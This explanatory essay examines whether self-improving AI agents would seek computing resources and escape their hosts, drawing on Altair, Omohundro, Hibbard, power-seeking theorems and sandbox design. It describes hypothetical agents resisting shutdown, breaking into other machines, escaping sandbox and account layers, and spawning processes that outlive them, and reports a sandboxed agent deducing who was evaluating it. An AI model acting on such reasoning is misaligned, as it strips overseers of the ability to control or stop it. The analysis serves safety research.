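# Self-improving agents, computing resources and independence from the process that runs them

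## What does it mean for an agent to run inside another computation?

A self-improving agent is a computer program that chooses actions to reach a goal and can rewrite itself, or build a successor, to reach that goal better. Like any program, it needs a processor to run its instructions, memory to hold its data, and electricity for both. It gets these from a larger computation that runs it, called its host or parent. The host can usually slow, pause, change or end the program.

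People who study the risks of advanced AI have long wondered what a capable agent would do about this dependence. It might try to get more computing power and energy than its host gives it, or to escape the host's control, and the people in charge might not know beforehand how long they can safely let it run. Alex Altair, a researcher in the field, made these points in three sentences of the essay *Computation hazards*, posted on the web forum LessWrong in June 2012.

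### Agents, goals and compute

Altair defined an agent as a computation that chooses between possible actions based on their consequences. A chess program is an agent in this sense, though only within the game, because it compares the positions its moves would lead to. A program that switches the heating on whenever the temperature falls below 18 degrees is not an agent, because it doesn't predict what the heating will do.

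Economists have a standard way to write down what such an agent is after. A utility function, U, gives every possible outcome a number, and a higher number means that the agent ranks the outcome higher. Because few actions have certain results, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the products:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action and o ranges over the possible outcomes. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, EU. Suppose one action has an 80 percent chance of an outcome with utility 10, another has a 50 percent chance of an outcome with utility 20, and each otherwise yields zero. Their expected utilities are 8 and 10, so the agent takes the second.

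The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave a reason to expect capable agents to fit this description. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) imagined someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Such a traveller goes round in circles, spending time and energy without ending up better off. An agent that can inspect its own program has an incentive to remove such flaws, and at the limit it behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. This leaves open how close any real program comes to that limit.

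Most current AI agents are built around a language model, a neural network trained on text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that such an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model chooses an action, such as running a command or searching the web. A surrounding program carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads next, repeating this loop until the task is done or the program reaches a maximum number of steps. Willison's definition describes how the system is built. Experiments have to establish whether the model weighs consequences as the formula describes, and arguments about ideal agents apply to language models only to the extent that they do.

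Compute means processor time and memory. Self-improvement covers several different changes. Pirch and colleagues describe a family of agent programs that can install new skills or modify their own code, the best known of which is the open-source OpenClaw. These changes affect the program around the model but not the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the network. An agent could also alter the weights or design a new model. Omohundro explained in his lecture that any of these changes would appeal to an agent with a goal, because it would benefit from greater efficiency or faster learning over its whole future.

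### How a host starts, limits and ends a program

The most familiar host is a computer's operating system. A running program is called a process, and it can start other processes, called its children. The textbook chapter *Mechanism: Limited Direct Execution* (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019) describes how the operating system runs a process. The system adds the new process to a list, allocates memory for it, loads its code and jumps to the first instruction. When the program finishes, the system frees the memory and removes the process from the list.

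Keeping control in between is hard because the operating system does not run on a processor while a process occupies it, and so cannot intervene. Early versions of the Macintosh system relied on programs to hand the processor back from time to time, so if a program got stuck in an endless loop, the user had to restart the machine. The lasting solution was a hardware timer. Every few milliseconds, it interrupts whatever is running and returns the processor to the operating system, which can then let the process continue or switch to another.

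The hardware also has two modes, and ordinary programs run in the restricted one. They must go through the operating system for privileged operations, such as reading a disk or obtaining more memory. This restriction doesn't depend on a program's cooperation, because if the program attempts a privileged operation directly, the processor transfers control to the operating system, which will probably end the program.

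One host can also run inside another. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) documents the Linux feature that divides a machine's resources among nested groups of processes. A child process starts in its parent's group. A group can distribute only the resources it received from the group above it, and no setting lower down can override a limit set nearer the root. A single command freezes or kills a group and all its descendants. Heo acknowledges that memory accounting is "not completely water-tight".

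However, a child process can outlive its parent. On Unix-like systems, when the parent ends first, the operating system assigns the orphaned child a new parent, and the child keeps running. It no longer depends on the process that created it, but the operating system still controls it completely.

An ordinary process responds to its memory limit or possible termination only if a programmer wrote instructions for doing so. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, writes that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". Foster notes that operating systems impose resource limits from outside and treat the end of a process as a mere event. A program that chooses actions by their consequences can take its memory limit and possible termination into account like any other facts that affect whether it will reach its goal.

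### Altair's three claims

Altair used "computation hazard" to mean a large harm that may arise merely from running a vast amount of computation. Leo and Pablo's (2020) encyclopedia entry, which dates Altair's essay to 13 June 2012, gives "metacomputational hazard" as another name for it. One of Altair's examples is a program that predicts people's behaviour by modelling them so exactly that the models can suffer. The general argument is that a large computation probably runs many different algorithms, and many algorithms are hazards, so a larger computation is more likely to include one, other things being equal.

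Altair considered agents the clearest danger of this kind, and made three claims about a self-improving one that starts up inside a larger computation:

1. Once it is intelligent enough, the agent will try to acquire more resources, such as computing hardware and energy.
2. It may also try to free itself from the control of the parent computation.
3. It is difficult to say how far anyone can safely run the agent before it becomes a hazard.

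The first claim is stronger than the second because it uses "will" rather than "may". A single sufficiently intelligent agent that sought no further resources would disprove the first as worded, while one plausible case is enough to support the second. Both are about what agents attempt, not whether they succeed. The third is about human knowledge, and it could be true of an agent that would never have done any harm, if nobody could find that out.

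The claims also depend on one another. Altair gave no measure of "sufficiently intelligent". If the attempts begin at some unknown level of intelligence, and the agent improves itself towards that level at an unknown speed, nobody can say at which step to stop. Altair pictured that speed as the result of a feedback loop. A student can use her intelligence to learn chemistry, which helps her decide what to study next, but she cannot rewire her brain to learn faster. A program that could do the equivalent would become better at improving itself. joaolkf's *Computation Hazard*, on LessWrong's wiki, singles out self-improving agents for the same reason, that their powers can grow "rapidly and unpredictably".

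Altair presented this as a summary of ideas already circulating on the forum and thanked Eliezer Yudkowsky, Daniel Dewey, Paul Christiano and Nick Beckstead, among others. In the discussion that followed, Altair conceded that "computation hazard" might not be a very useful category, but the three claims do not depend on it. The essay states them in a few lines, with little argument, so they need support from elsewhere.

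### Two older ideas

The feedback loop goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *The Scientist Speculates* (1962), he proposed building a machine with a child's latent intelligence, educating it, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". His plan included both better design and more hardware.

History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reprints the famous version, which came three years later. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The reprint ends before Good's closing condition, that the machine would be humanity's last necessary invention only if it were "docile enough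 to tell us how to keep it under control". The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge included that condition when he quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess what principles the machines designed by ultraintelligent machines would use. This is an early form of Altair's third claim, since it is hard to set a safe limit for a machine whose principles nobody can foresee. Good called the intelligence explosion unquestionable, although the argument as quoted shows only that each machine could design a better one, not how much better it would be or how much hardware it would need.

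The first two claims have a closer precedent in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), published in a conference volume in February 2008. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include drives to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources, all of which help with almost any goal.

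The lecture on the paper illustrated the point with a chess-playing robot. Omohundro predicted that, unless its designers took great care, the robot would resist being switched off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and take resources that belonged to others. He also discussed the host. If programmers put operating-system barriers between a system and its own code, a system with reason to change that code would treat the barriers as problems to solve. Omohundro's qualifier "unless explicitly counteracted" allows for a designer preventing all this, a possibility that Altair's "will" excludes.

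### Planned and unplanned agents

Omohundro was talking about machines that people build as agents. Altair's wording is broader and covers any large computation that starts to run the beginnings of an agent, even if nobody knew the agent was there.

In the planned case, a host runs the agent on purpose. For example, a company trains a language model on its own machines, or a user starts an agent program and gives it a task. The operators know that the program they are running may act as an agent. They choose which commands it can issue and can watch how it uses them. Training a language model counts as a planned case even though the developers do not write the model's goals by hand. They adjust its weights according to measured performance and find out afterwards what the training has produced.

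In the unplanned case, an agent arises inside a computation with another purpose. Altair's candidates include evolutionary programs, which generate large numbers of algorithms and score each only by its results. One of those algorithms might happen to be an agent. It would start with few ways to act, since nobody would have given it tools or a network connection, and it might influence the world only through the score that the search records. But nobody would be watching for it, and the limits on the search would be meant to save money or time rather than to contain an agent. Critics doubt that a search of any feasible size would produce one.

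The third claim changes depending on whether the agent was planned. Operators need to predict the behaviour of a planned agent, which they can name and test, but they would first have to notice that an unplanned one exists.

### The layers of a host

Altair wrote of "the parent computation" in the singular. A present AI agent has several parents, one around another.

The innermost layer is the agent program that runs the loop. Pirch and colleagues compare it to the core of an operating system. In their comparison, the language model is like an untrusted user, its tools correspond to requests for privileged operations, and the agent program decides which requests to grant. Around this there is often a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. According to the review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), coding agents like OpenAI's Codex run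 each task in a separate cloud sandbox with its own copy of the files, restricted network access and a resource quota. The sandbox runs on machines rented through a cloud account, and a company or institute pays for that account and can close it.

The model may run on different servers from the sandbox. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, runs many of its tests with a program called Inspect. As AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains, Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model asks for. Even if a command took effect beyond the sandbox, the weights would still be on the same servers, and whoever runs those servers could cut the model off. AISI therefore rates isolation on three axes: which tools the model can use, how well the sandbox protects the machine underneath, and which outside systems the model can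 reach over the network.

An agent can also learn about the outer layers without leaving the inner ones. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports an experiment in which researchers put OpenClaw in a sandbox and told it to find out as much as it could about how and why it was there. OpenClaw identified AISI by name, worked out which cloud provider AISI used, and pieced together a timeline of some of its research, all while its program was still running in AISI's sandbox, on AISI's account.

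"Freeing itself from the parent" can therefore mean several things. An agent might get around the rules of its agent program but remain in the sandbox, or leave the sandbox but remain on the company's account, where the company can still shut the machines down. It might also start a second agent that keeps running after the first has ended. Foster raises this possibility as a gap in how current systems manage the life of a program. Even an agent that copied itself to a server on another continent would still depend on a host, because somebody owns that server, pays for its electricity and can switch it off.

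## Why would more computing power and energy serve almost any goal?

Altair's first claim covers self-improving agents in general, whatever their purpose. It therefore requires a reason why a chess program and a bridge-design program would both try to get more processors and electricity. The usual answer is that getting these resources is an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps with some other goal and not for its own sake.

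### From a goal to a need for resources

Omohundro argued in his 2008 lecture that almost any action uses some space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can still do useful work). A system with more of these can do more towards its goal, so actions that obtain them tend to have high expected utility. The argument applies to any system that has a goal, however it is built.

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) argues that a chess robot would seek more resources. It needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. If its utility function counts only games won, that function doesn't penalise breaking into computers or robbing banks. The robot would also prefer to get resources early, because it could use them for longer and keep competitors from taking them.

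An agent can also make better use of what it already has. Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", it should shift resources to the part of itself where one more unit would add the most expected utility, until one more unit would add the same amount in every part. If an extra gigabyte of memory would improve the robot's chess more than an extra processor at the same price, the robot should get the memory first. By the same logic, an agent should seek more compute only while doing so helps its goal more than the same effort spent on something else.

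In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reduced the argument to the claim that a system that aims to play chess well should try to get more resources if they would improve its play. They would improve the play of a program that searches through possible moves, since a deeper search usually finds better ones. But they wouldn't help a noughts and crosses program that can already work through every possible game on a cheap phone and never lose. The condition can also fail when the goal concerns the resources themselves, such as finishing a task with as little electricity as possible.

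Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the point more cautiously than Altair did, writing in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that access to additional resources "could acquire instrumental value", depending on the system and the constraints it operates under. Several theorems address the separate question of how many goals meet the condition.

### An agent that models its own limits

Bill Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gave the argument a more mathematical form. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, started from an idealised agent that learns a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed. The agent uses the model to value each possible action:

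v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) × v(hao)

Here h is the history so far, a is the action, and o ranges over the observations that might follow. The model supplies ρ, the probability of each observation, and hao is the history extended by the action and the observation. To value that longer history, the agent must consider its next action, then the observations that might follow it, and so on. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each step, looking six steps ahead means considering a trillion continuations.

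No real agent can carry this calculation very far. It has to approximate by looking fewer steps ahead or using a rougher model, and its errors sometimes lead it to choose a worse action. More compute would make the approximations more accurate. Hibbard concluded that an agent which models the consequences of its own resource limits will act to increase its computing resources.

The idealised agent would not seek more computing power, because it is defined as able to finish every calculation in time. Hibbard also proved that such an agent would never modify itself if the environment can affect it only through its observations and it changes itself only for a strict improvement. It already follows the best available policy, so no replacement could score higher. In Hibbard's account, then, an agent seeks more compute because it has too little, and it must be able to represent that shortage.

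An agent cannot work out what it would decide with more compute, because that would take the compute it lacks. Hibbard proposed that it instead learn a model of itself from records of its past actions and the utility that followed. He cited earlier research on chess programs that found an approximate relationship between how many moves ahead a program searches and its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Programmers can use that relationship to predict how well an improved program will play before they build it. An agent could learn a similar relationship for itself, although it might not hold for amounts of compute far beyond any the agent had tried.

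Hibbard disliked the word "drive" for this behaviour. In his framework, an agent has no aims except its utility function, and it takes resources only when doing so raises expected utility. If the function gives low values to futures in which the agent takes things from people, taking them can lower expected utility. Hibbard doubted that anyone could write down all the necessary exceptions as rules, and proposed that AI systems learn human values statistically instead.

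### More options and their price

Both arguments rely on a simple fact about choice. Let A be the set of plans an agent can carry out now, and B the set it could carry out with more compute. Write V(A) for the highest expected utility of any plan in A, and V(B) for the highest in B. If B contains every plan in A, and those plans keep their expected utilities, then

V(B) ≥ V(A)

The inequality holds because the best plan in A is also in B, so the agent can do at least as well as before by ignoring the new plans. The sign is "greater than or equal to" because the new plans may all be worse than the old best one. For the perfect noughts-and-crosses player, the two sides are equal.

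Hibbard had seen the value of having options in a program he wrote in 1980 to play the board game Othello. The program scored each position as a weighted sum of several features and learned the weights from experience. Its play improved greatly when he added a feature that counted its own available moves and subtracted its opponent's. After that, nobody in his university department could beat it, and its human opponents often had only one or two legal moves.

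Unlike a legal move in Othello, a processor takes resources to keep available. If acquiring the extra compute lowers the agent's utility by c, the agent gains only when V(B) − V(A) is greater than c. Acquisition also takes time, and some plans will have lost their value by the time the hardware arrives.

The assumption that the old plans keep their value can fail when other people react. A company that catches an agent using servers without permission may shut it down, and the agent can then no longer carry out plans that were available before. The inequality also compares only the best available plans, which the agent still has to find. A longer list of plans takes longer to search, and an agent that misjudges the new ones can choose a worse plan.

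The value of compute may also depend on how much a rival has. Hibbard ran experiments with matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Each program kept a table for predicting its opponent, and the table grew when the program won and shrank when it lost. Across a wide range of settings, one program eventually held all the resources and the other could never recover. But a player that picks heads or tails at random, with equal probability, wins half its games on average, however large its opponent's table is. A larger table would help that player only if it tried to exploit a predictable opponent.

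### One answer among a trillion

Suppose an agent has 24 hours to find the one correct answer among 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) equally likely candidates. Its machine checks a million candidates a second, or 86.4 billion a day, so it has a 7.9 percent chance of success. Ten such machines would raise that to 79 percent, and about 12.7 times the original computing power would make success certain.

Now let success be worth 100 units of utility, and let each extra machine cost 5 units for the day:

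| Compute, as a multiple of one machine | Chance of success | Expected utility before costs | Cost of extra machines | Net expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9% | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | 39% | 39 | 20 | 19 |
| 10 | 79% | 79 | 45 | 34 |
| 12.7 | 100% | 100 | 59 | 41 |
| 20 | 100% | 100 | 95 | 5 |

Each extra machine adds 7.9 units and costs 5, so the agent should keep adding machines until it has 12.7 machines' worth of compute. Beyond that point, more compute adds nothing, so buying it lowers the total. If each machine cost more than 7.9 units, the agent should not add any, even though extra compute would still improve its chances.

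The deadline matters as much as the price. Without a deadline, the agent could reach its goal with the hardware it already had, because a single machine would be certain to find the answer within 12.7 days. A faster method of checking candidates would have the same effect as more machines. The agent also needs to keep track of which candidates it has tried. If it guessed at random, with repeats, 12.7 times the compute would give it only a 63 percent chance of success, and no finite amount would make success certain.

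### Does a limited goal remove the incentive?

In this example the agent has no use for more compute once it has the answer. But even a goal with a definite end may be unsafe, according to an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the economist Joshua Gans (2018) describes in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. Suppose an AI has the goal of making one million paperclips. After making them, it cannot be completely sure that it counted correctly, so it makes more. If the goal is exactly one million, it spends resources on getting better at checking the number, and this could eventually consume everything available.

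The argument assumes a Bayesian agent, which revises its probabilities in light of evidence according to this rule:

odds of success after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if it succeeded) / P(evidence if it failed)

A correct-looking count is strong evidence of success, but a faulty counter could also produce one. If the agent started with any doubt, some doubt therefore remains after every count.

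The agent can reduce that doubt by recounting, but each recount adds less than the one before. Suppose success is worth 100 units of utility and the agent sees a 1 percent chance that it miscounted. The doubt then puts one unit of expected utility at risk, so all possible recounts together are worth at most one unit. If each recount catches nine-tenths of any remaining errors, which the agent can then repair, the first adds 0.9 units, the second 0.09 and the third 0.009. If a recount uses resources worth 0.01 units, the agent should stop after two. If each recount used a tenth as much, the agent should do only one more.

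So the agent keeps checking forever only if checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do. However, its own utility function determines what counts as a downside. People would see converting a city into checking equipment as an enormous loss, but an agent that cares only about its million paperclips would count only the effort and the risk of failure. Those might be very small for a capable enough agent.

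The computer scientist Marvin Minsky gave a related example, in which an AI takes over Earth's resources to build supercomputers that could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. That goal also has an end, but nobody could say beforehand how much computing it would take, so such an agent had reason to want a large reserve. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the hypothesis with far less than a planet's worth of hardware. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The next day, independent mathematicians announced that they had verified it with multiple proof-checking programs. Adding a second program guards against a bug in the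 first, but the benefit of adding another would be almost zero by the hundredth.

Discounting, which means giving less weight to later benefits, also weakens the incentive in some cases. Suppose an agent values a benefit 10 percent less for each day it is delayed. It would give up 5 units today for a machine that brings in 7.9 units four days from now, but not if the benefit came a day later. Discounting makes no difference when the agent would give up the units and receive the benefit on the same future day, because both amounts shrink by the same factor. An agent that discounts heavily may therefore refuse to invest today but still plan to acquire resources later, when they will bring an immediate benefit.

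A designer could instead set a threshold for sufficient confidence, say 99.9 percent. If the agent halts when its estimate passes that level, it has no use for more compute after that. If it maximises its chance of reaching the threshold, it may still gain by collecting more resources first. An agent that accepts any plan above the threshold has no reason to prefer a plan that uses few resources to one that uses many, unless the designer adds one.

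Gans also asked when a paperclip-making AI would take everything. In his model, each person has some resources and a certain strength. The AI can take the resources of anyone weaker than itself, but it must spend resources to become stronger. If overtaking the next person always gains the AI more than it spends, it continues until it has everything. Otherwise it may stop earlier. An AI that starts with no strength must get its first resources without spending any, perhaps by persuading people. It also couldn't use everything at first, because paperclips require particular metals and equipment, so it would have to spend resources on technology that could turn other materials into paperclips.

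Gans then gave a reason why the AI might not seek more power. If it could gain power only by building another AI that specialises in accumulating power, the new AI would keep whatever it seized. The paperclip maker would lose control of the new AI, just as people might lose control of the paperclip maker. Foreseeing this, the paperclip maker would not build it. This argument would not apply to an AI that could increase its own power directly, or one that could reliably give its successor the goal of making paperclips.

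### The physical price of computation

Computer scientists usually measure the complexity of a computation by how many elementary steps and how much memory it takes. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, also count the physical resources it requires, including energy, free energy and entropy (a measure of disorder). An agent that runs more computation on the same kind of machine needs more electricity, and its host has to remove more heat.

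Physics sets a minimum for one common operation, erasing a bit. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it has a fixed value, so the memory has become more orderly. By the second law of thermodynamics, disorder must increase by at least as much somewhere else, which in practice means that the computer gives off heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the smallest possible amount:

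E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

Present chips use far more. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) collects estimates for the standard type of processor, which give these comparisons:

| Operation | Energy in joules | Multiple of Landauer's minimum for one bit |
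|---|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 10^-16 to 10^-13 | 35,000 to 35 million |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 6 × 10^-13 | about 200 million |
| Reading or writing one bit in main memory | 5 × 10^-12 | about 1.7 billion |

*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives a lower figure for switching, about 10^-17 joules, which is still about 3,500 times the minimum. Moving data uses more energy than switching. Fetching a 16-bit number from main memory takes about 500 times as much energy as doing one arithmetic operation on it, so an agent could save a lot of energy by reorganising how it uses memory.

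The gap may narrow. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), the number of computations per unit of energy doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, and at that pace would reach Landauer's limit within 15 to 60 years. Only reversible computing avoids this limit. In reversible computing, a program never discards information, so its inputs can be reconstructed from its outputs. Known physics sets no minimum energy for such computations, but they need specially designed circuits and may need much more memory.

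The search among 2^40 candidates takes far more energy in practice than the theoretical minimum. Even if each check erased a million bits, Landauer's minimum for the whole search would be about three thousandths of a joule. An agent's machine drawing 100 watts would use about 31 kilowatt-hours, or 110 million joules, to check every candidate. That total is the same whether one machine runs for 12.7 days or the equivalent of 12.7 machines runs for one day. To finish in a day, the agent needs more hardware and a supply of about 1,270 watts, but no more energy overall.

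## Do most possible goals lead to seeking resources?

More compute helps a chess program but can't improve a program that already plays noughts and crosses perfectly. Altair's first claim covers every sufficiently intelligent self-improving agent, so it matters how many goals are like chess in this way. The idea that many different goals share the same useful means is usually called instrumental convergence. In 2012 Bostrom argued that some things, such as resources, would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of goals, and that many intelligent agents would therefore probably pursue them.

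That inference runs together three claims:

1. Resources are useful for most goals.
2. An agent that always follows the best plan for its goal would take them.
3. A system that people have trained will take them.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow gives an everyday example of something useful but not worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve various ends, but Gallow doesn't try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and might well fail. Trained systems add further uncertainty, because training may not produce the best plan and developers don't pick goals at random. Mathematicians and philosophers have proved theorems about ideal agents that bear on whether resources are useful and whether they are worth pursuing. Whether a trained system would seek them also depends on what training does.

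### Counting the goals that favour more options

Suppose an agent makes a single choice. One option leads to a final state, A. The other leads to a junction where the agent can pick any of three final states, B, C or D. The agent stays in its final state forever, so only the reward of that state matters. Nobody knows the agent's goal, so draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward:

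P(the junction is the better option) = P(B, C or D has the highest reward) = 3/4

If A stands for being switched off, three-quarters of these random goals favour staying on. With 99 final states beyond the junction, the share would be 99 percent.

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a much more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They used Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of learning by reward. Each process has a finite number of states, a reward for each state, and actions that move the agent between states with fixed probabilities. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

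Their proof does not require the rewards to be independent. Suppose the rewards are 5 for A, 2 for B, 1 for C and 0 for D, so that A is the best state. Swapping the rewards of A and B makes B the best state. With any set of rewards, each assignment that favours A can be paired in this way with one that favours B, so at least as many reassignments of the same four numbers favour the junction as favour A. This is what Turner and colleagues mean by "most" goals. In this example, 18 of the 24 reassignments favour the junction, again three-quarters. Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved the same lower bound for a slightly larger example in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022).

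The main theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. Suppose such an agent could reach two sets of long-run outcomes, that relabelling states would fit the smaller set inside the larger, and that neither set overlaps with the agent's other long-run outcomes. Then, for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of reassigning them among states make the larger set optimal as make the smaller one optimal. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so most reassignments make avoiding it optimal. In the video game Pac-Man, dying at once leads to one "game over" screen, whereas a surviving player can reach thousands of other outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes dying immediately optimal.

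Turner and colleagues also define power, as the average success an agent could have across a range of goals:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, R(s) is its reward, and V*(s) is the total reward the best policy would collect from there. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines the weight given to later rewards, and E is the average over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out a reward the agent can no longer influence, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, a far-sighted agent has power 1/2 in state A and 3/4 at the junction.

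The action that gives more power is not always the best one. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one move leads to a place with access to three final states, and another leads more directly to two of the same three. The first move gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is optimal for only a third of random goals, because for the rest the second move reaches the preferred final state sooner.

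None of these theorems is about gathering resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they warn that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

The results also depend on how the modeller divides the world into states. The philosopher David Thorstad examined these results in a working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, and again in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move between but never leave, and in which it only counts sheep. In the simple example, replacing A with nine such states would make 9 of the 12 final states harmless, so three-quarters of random goals would then favour the dead end.

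Thorstad argues that this leaves two possibilities. Agents might really prefer Dreamland, which would give designers an easy way to make them harmless. Or a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them similarly, which would make counting states a poor guide to its behaviour. The second seems more likely, and it makes the exact figure of three-quarters hard to apply to any real choice. It weakens the underlying idea less, because an agent that keeps running can bring about futures that differ, and many goals depend on those differences.

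### When would an ideal agent leave something alone?

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models resources directly. It divides the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent distributes its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions are possible there, and an action can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent places a value on the final state of each region and follows the strategy with the highest total.

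An agent is indifferent to a region if every state of that region has the same value to it, but it might still want the region's resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for getting them a "cheap lunch" if it yields new resources and replaces any it used. For example, solar panels take energy to make but later replace it. If the gains from such a plan would let the agent do strictly better elsewhere than it could without them, and the plan does not compete for resources the agent needs in other regions, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.

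The result extends to an agent that cares somewhat about the region. Write W for the utility it can get elsewhere with the region's resources, and u for the most it can get elsewhere without them. Let Δ be the largest difference that any change to the region could make to its utility. The agent is certain to take resources from the region if

W > u + Δ

A toy world called the Bit Universe illustrates this. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1. It tries to maximize its utility, which is the number of 1s in the regions it values. Suppose it values only its own region, which contains four 0s, and a neighboring region also has four bits. Using only its own region, it can burn two bits and turn the other two into 1s, for a utility of 2. If it burns the four neighboring bits instead, it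 can turn all four of its own into 1s, for a utility of 4.

If the agent also gains 1.5 units for leaving the neighbouring region untouched, it still burns the bits, because 4 is more than 2 + 1.5. If leaving the region untouched were worth 3 units, the agent would do so.

An agent may leave a region alone because taking its resources would use up more than it would gain, because it has no better use for them, or because it cares enough about keeping the region as it is. Caring about the region in some other way may not protect it. For example, a Bit Universe agent that values 1s in its neighbour's region changes or burns nearly every 0 there, whatever pattern the inhabitants preferred.

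Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer several optimistic arguments about advanced AI. In the model, an agent with no preferences about the human region trades only while trade brings in more than force would. This counters some researchers' argument that advanced AI would trade with people instead of taking from them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also dispute the claim that resources are so plentiful that a powerful AI would ignore humanity. An agent that can collect sunlight in the asteroid belt can also collect it on Earth, where each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules a day. Anyone who expects the agent to stay away must show that it would lose more by taking Earth's resources than it would gain.

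Outside the model, an agent is more likely to lose something by gathering resources. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Developing technology or hoarding resources would only delay the milk, so the rational agent does neither. The model leaves out this kind of delay. Its agent acts in every region at every step, so work in one region never has to wait while the agent gathers resources in another. The agent also cares only about the final outcome, not how long it takes. The theorem therefore applies best to a patient agent that can get resources while giving up almost nothing.

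Some people have replied to Gallow that a superintelligence will face much lower costs, so it will be more willing to accept them. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, and nobody can tell what a superintelligence will count as a cost without assuming something about its desires. That answer works well for costs such as broken laws or angry neighbours, which an agent may or may not care about, but less well for time and energy, because a more capable agent may need less of both to reach the same result.

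The model represents compute only crudely. Its agent, like Hibbard's idealised one, needs no extra compute to find the best strategy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest representing computing resources by letting the agent act only once every hundred turns until it acquires them. They leave to later work the question of whether an agent with limited reasoning, the case Hibbard considered, would have an additional incentive to acquire compute.

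### Does more compute make every outcome easier to reach?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney makes fewer assumptions about goals than Turner and colleagues, whose agents add up rewards over time. Tarsney's agent faces a series of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. Each plan gives the agent a lottery, which is a list of the probabilities of each outcome under that plan. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

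Tarsney then considers a "random agent". It maximises expected utility, but nobody knows which outcomes it prefers. No outcome is more likely than another to rank highly, no pattern of preferences is ruled out, and the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all the outcomes. "Wider range" can mean four different things, and each gives a different result when a random agent chooses between two positions:

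| Sense in which one position gives more power | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| Inclusion: it offers every lottery the other offers, and more | Is more likely to choose it than the other |
| Interiority: it extends the other's range of lotteries in every direction | Chooses it with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion: it offers more once the outcomes are relabelled | Is at least as likely to choose it as the other |
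| Permuted interiority: it extends the range in every direction once the outcomes are relabelled | Is more likely to choose it than the other |

Propositions 1 and 2 establish the results for inclusion and interiority. The inclusion result combines the option inequality with the fact that some possible preferences favour the new lotteries. Since none favours losing them, the larger set must be preferred more often than the smaller one.

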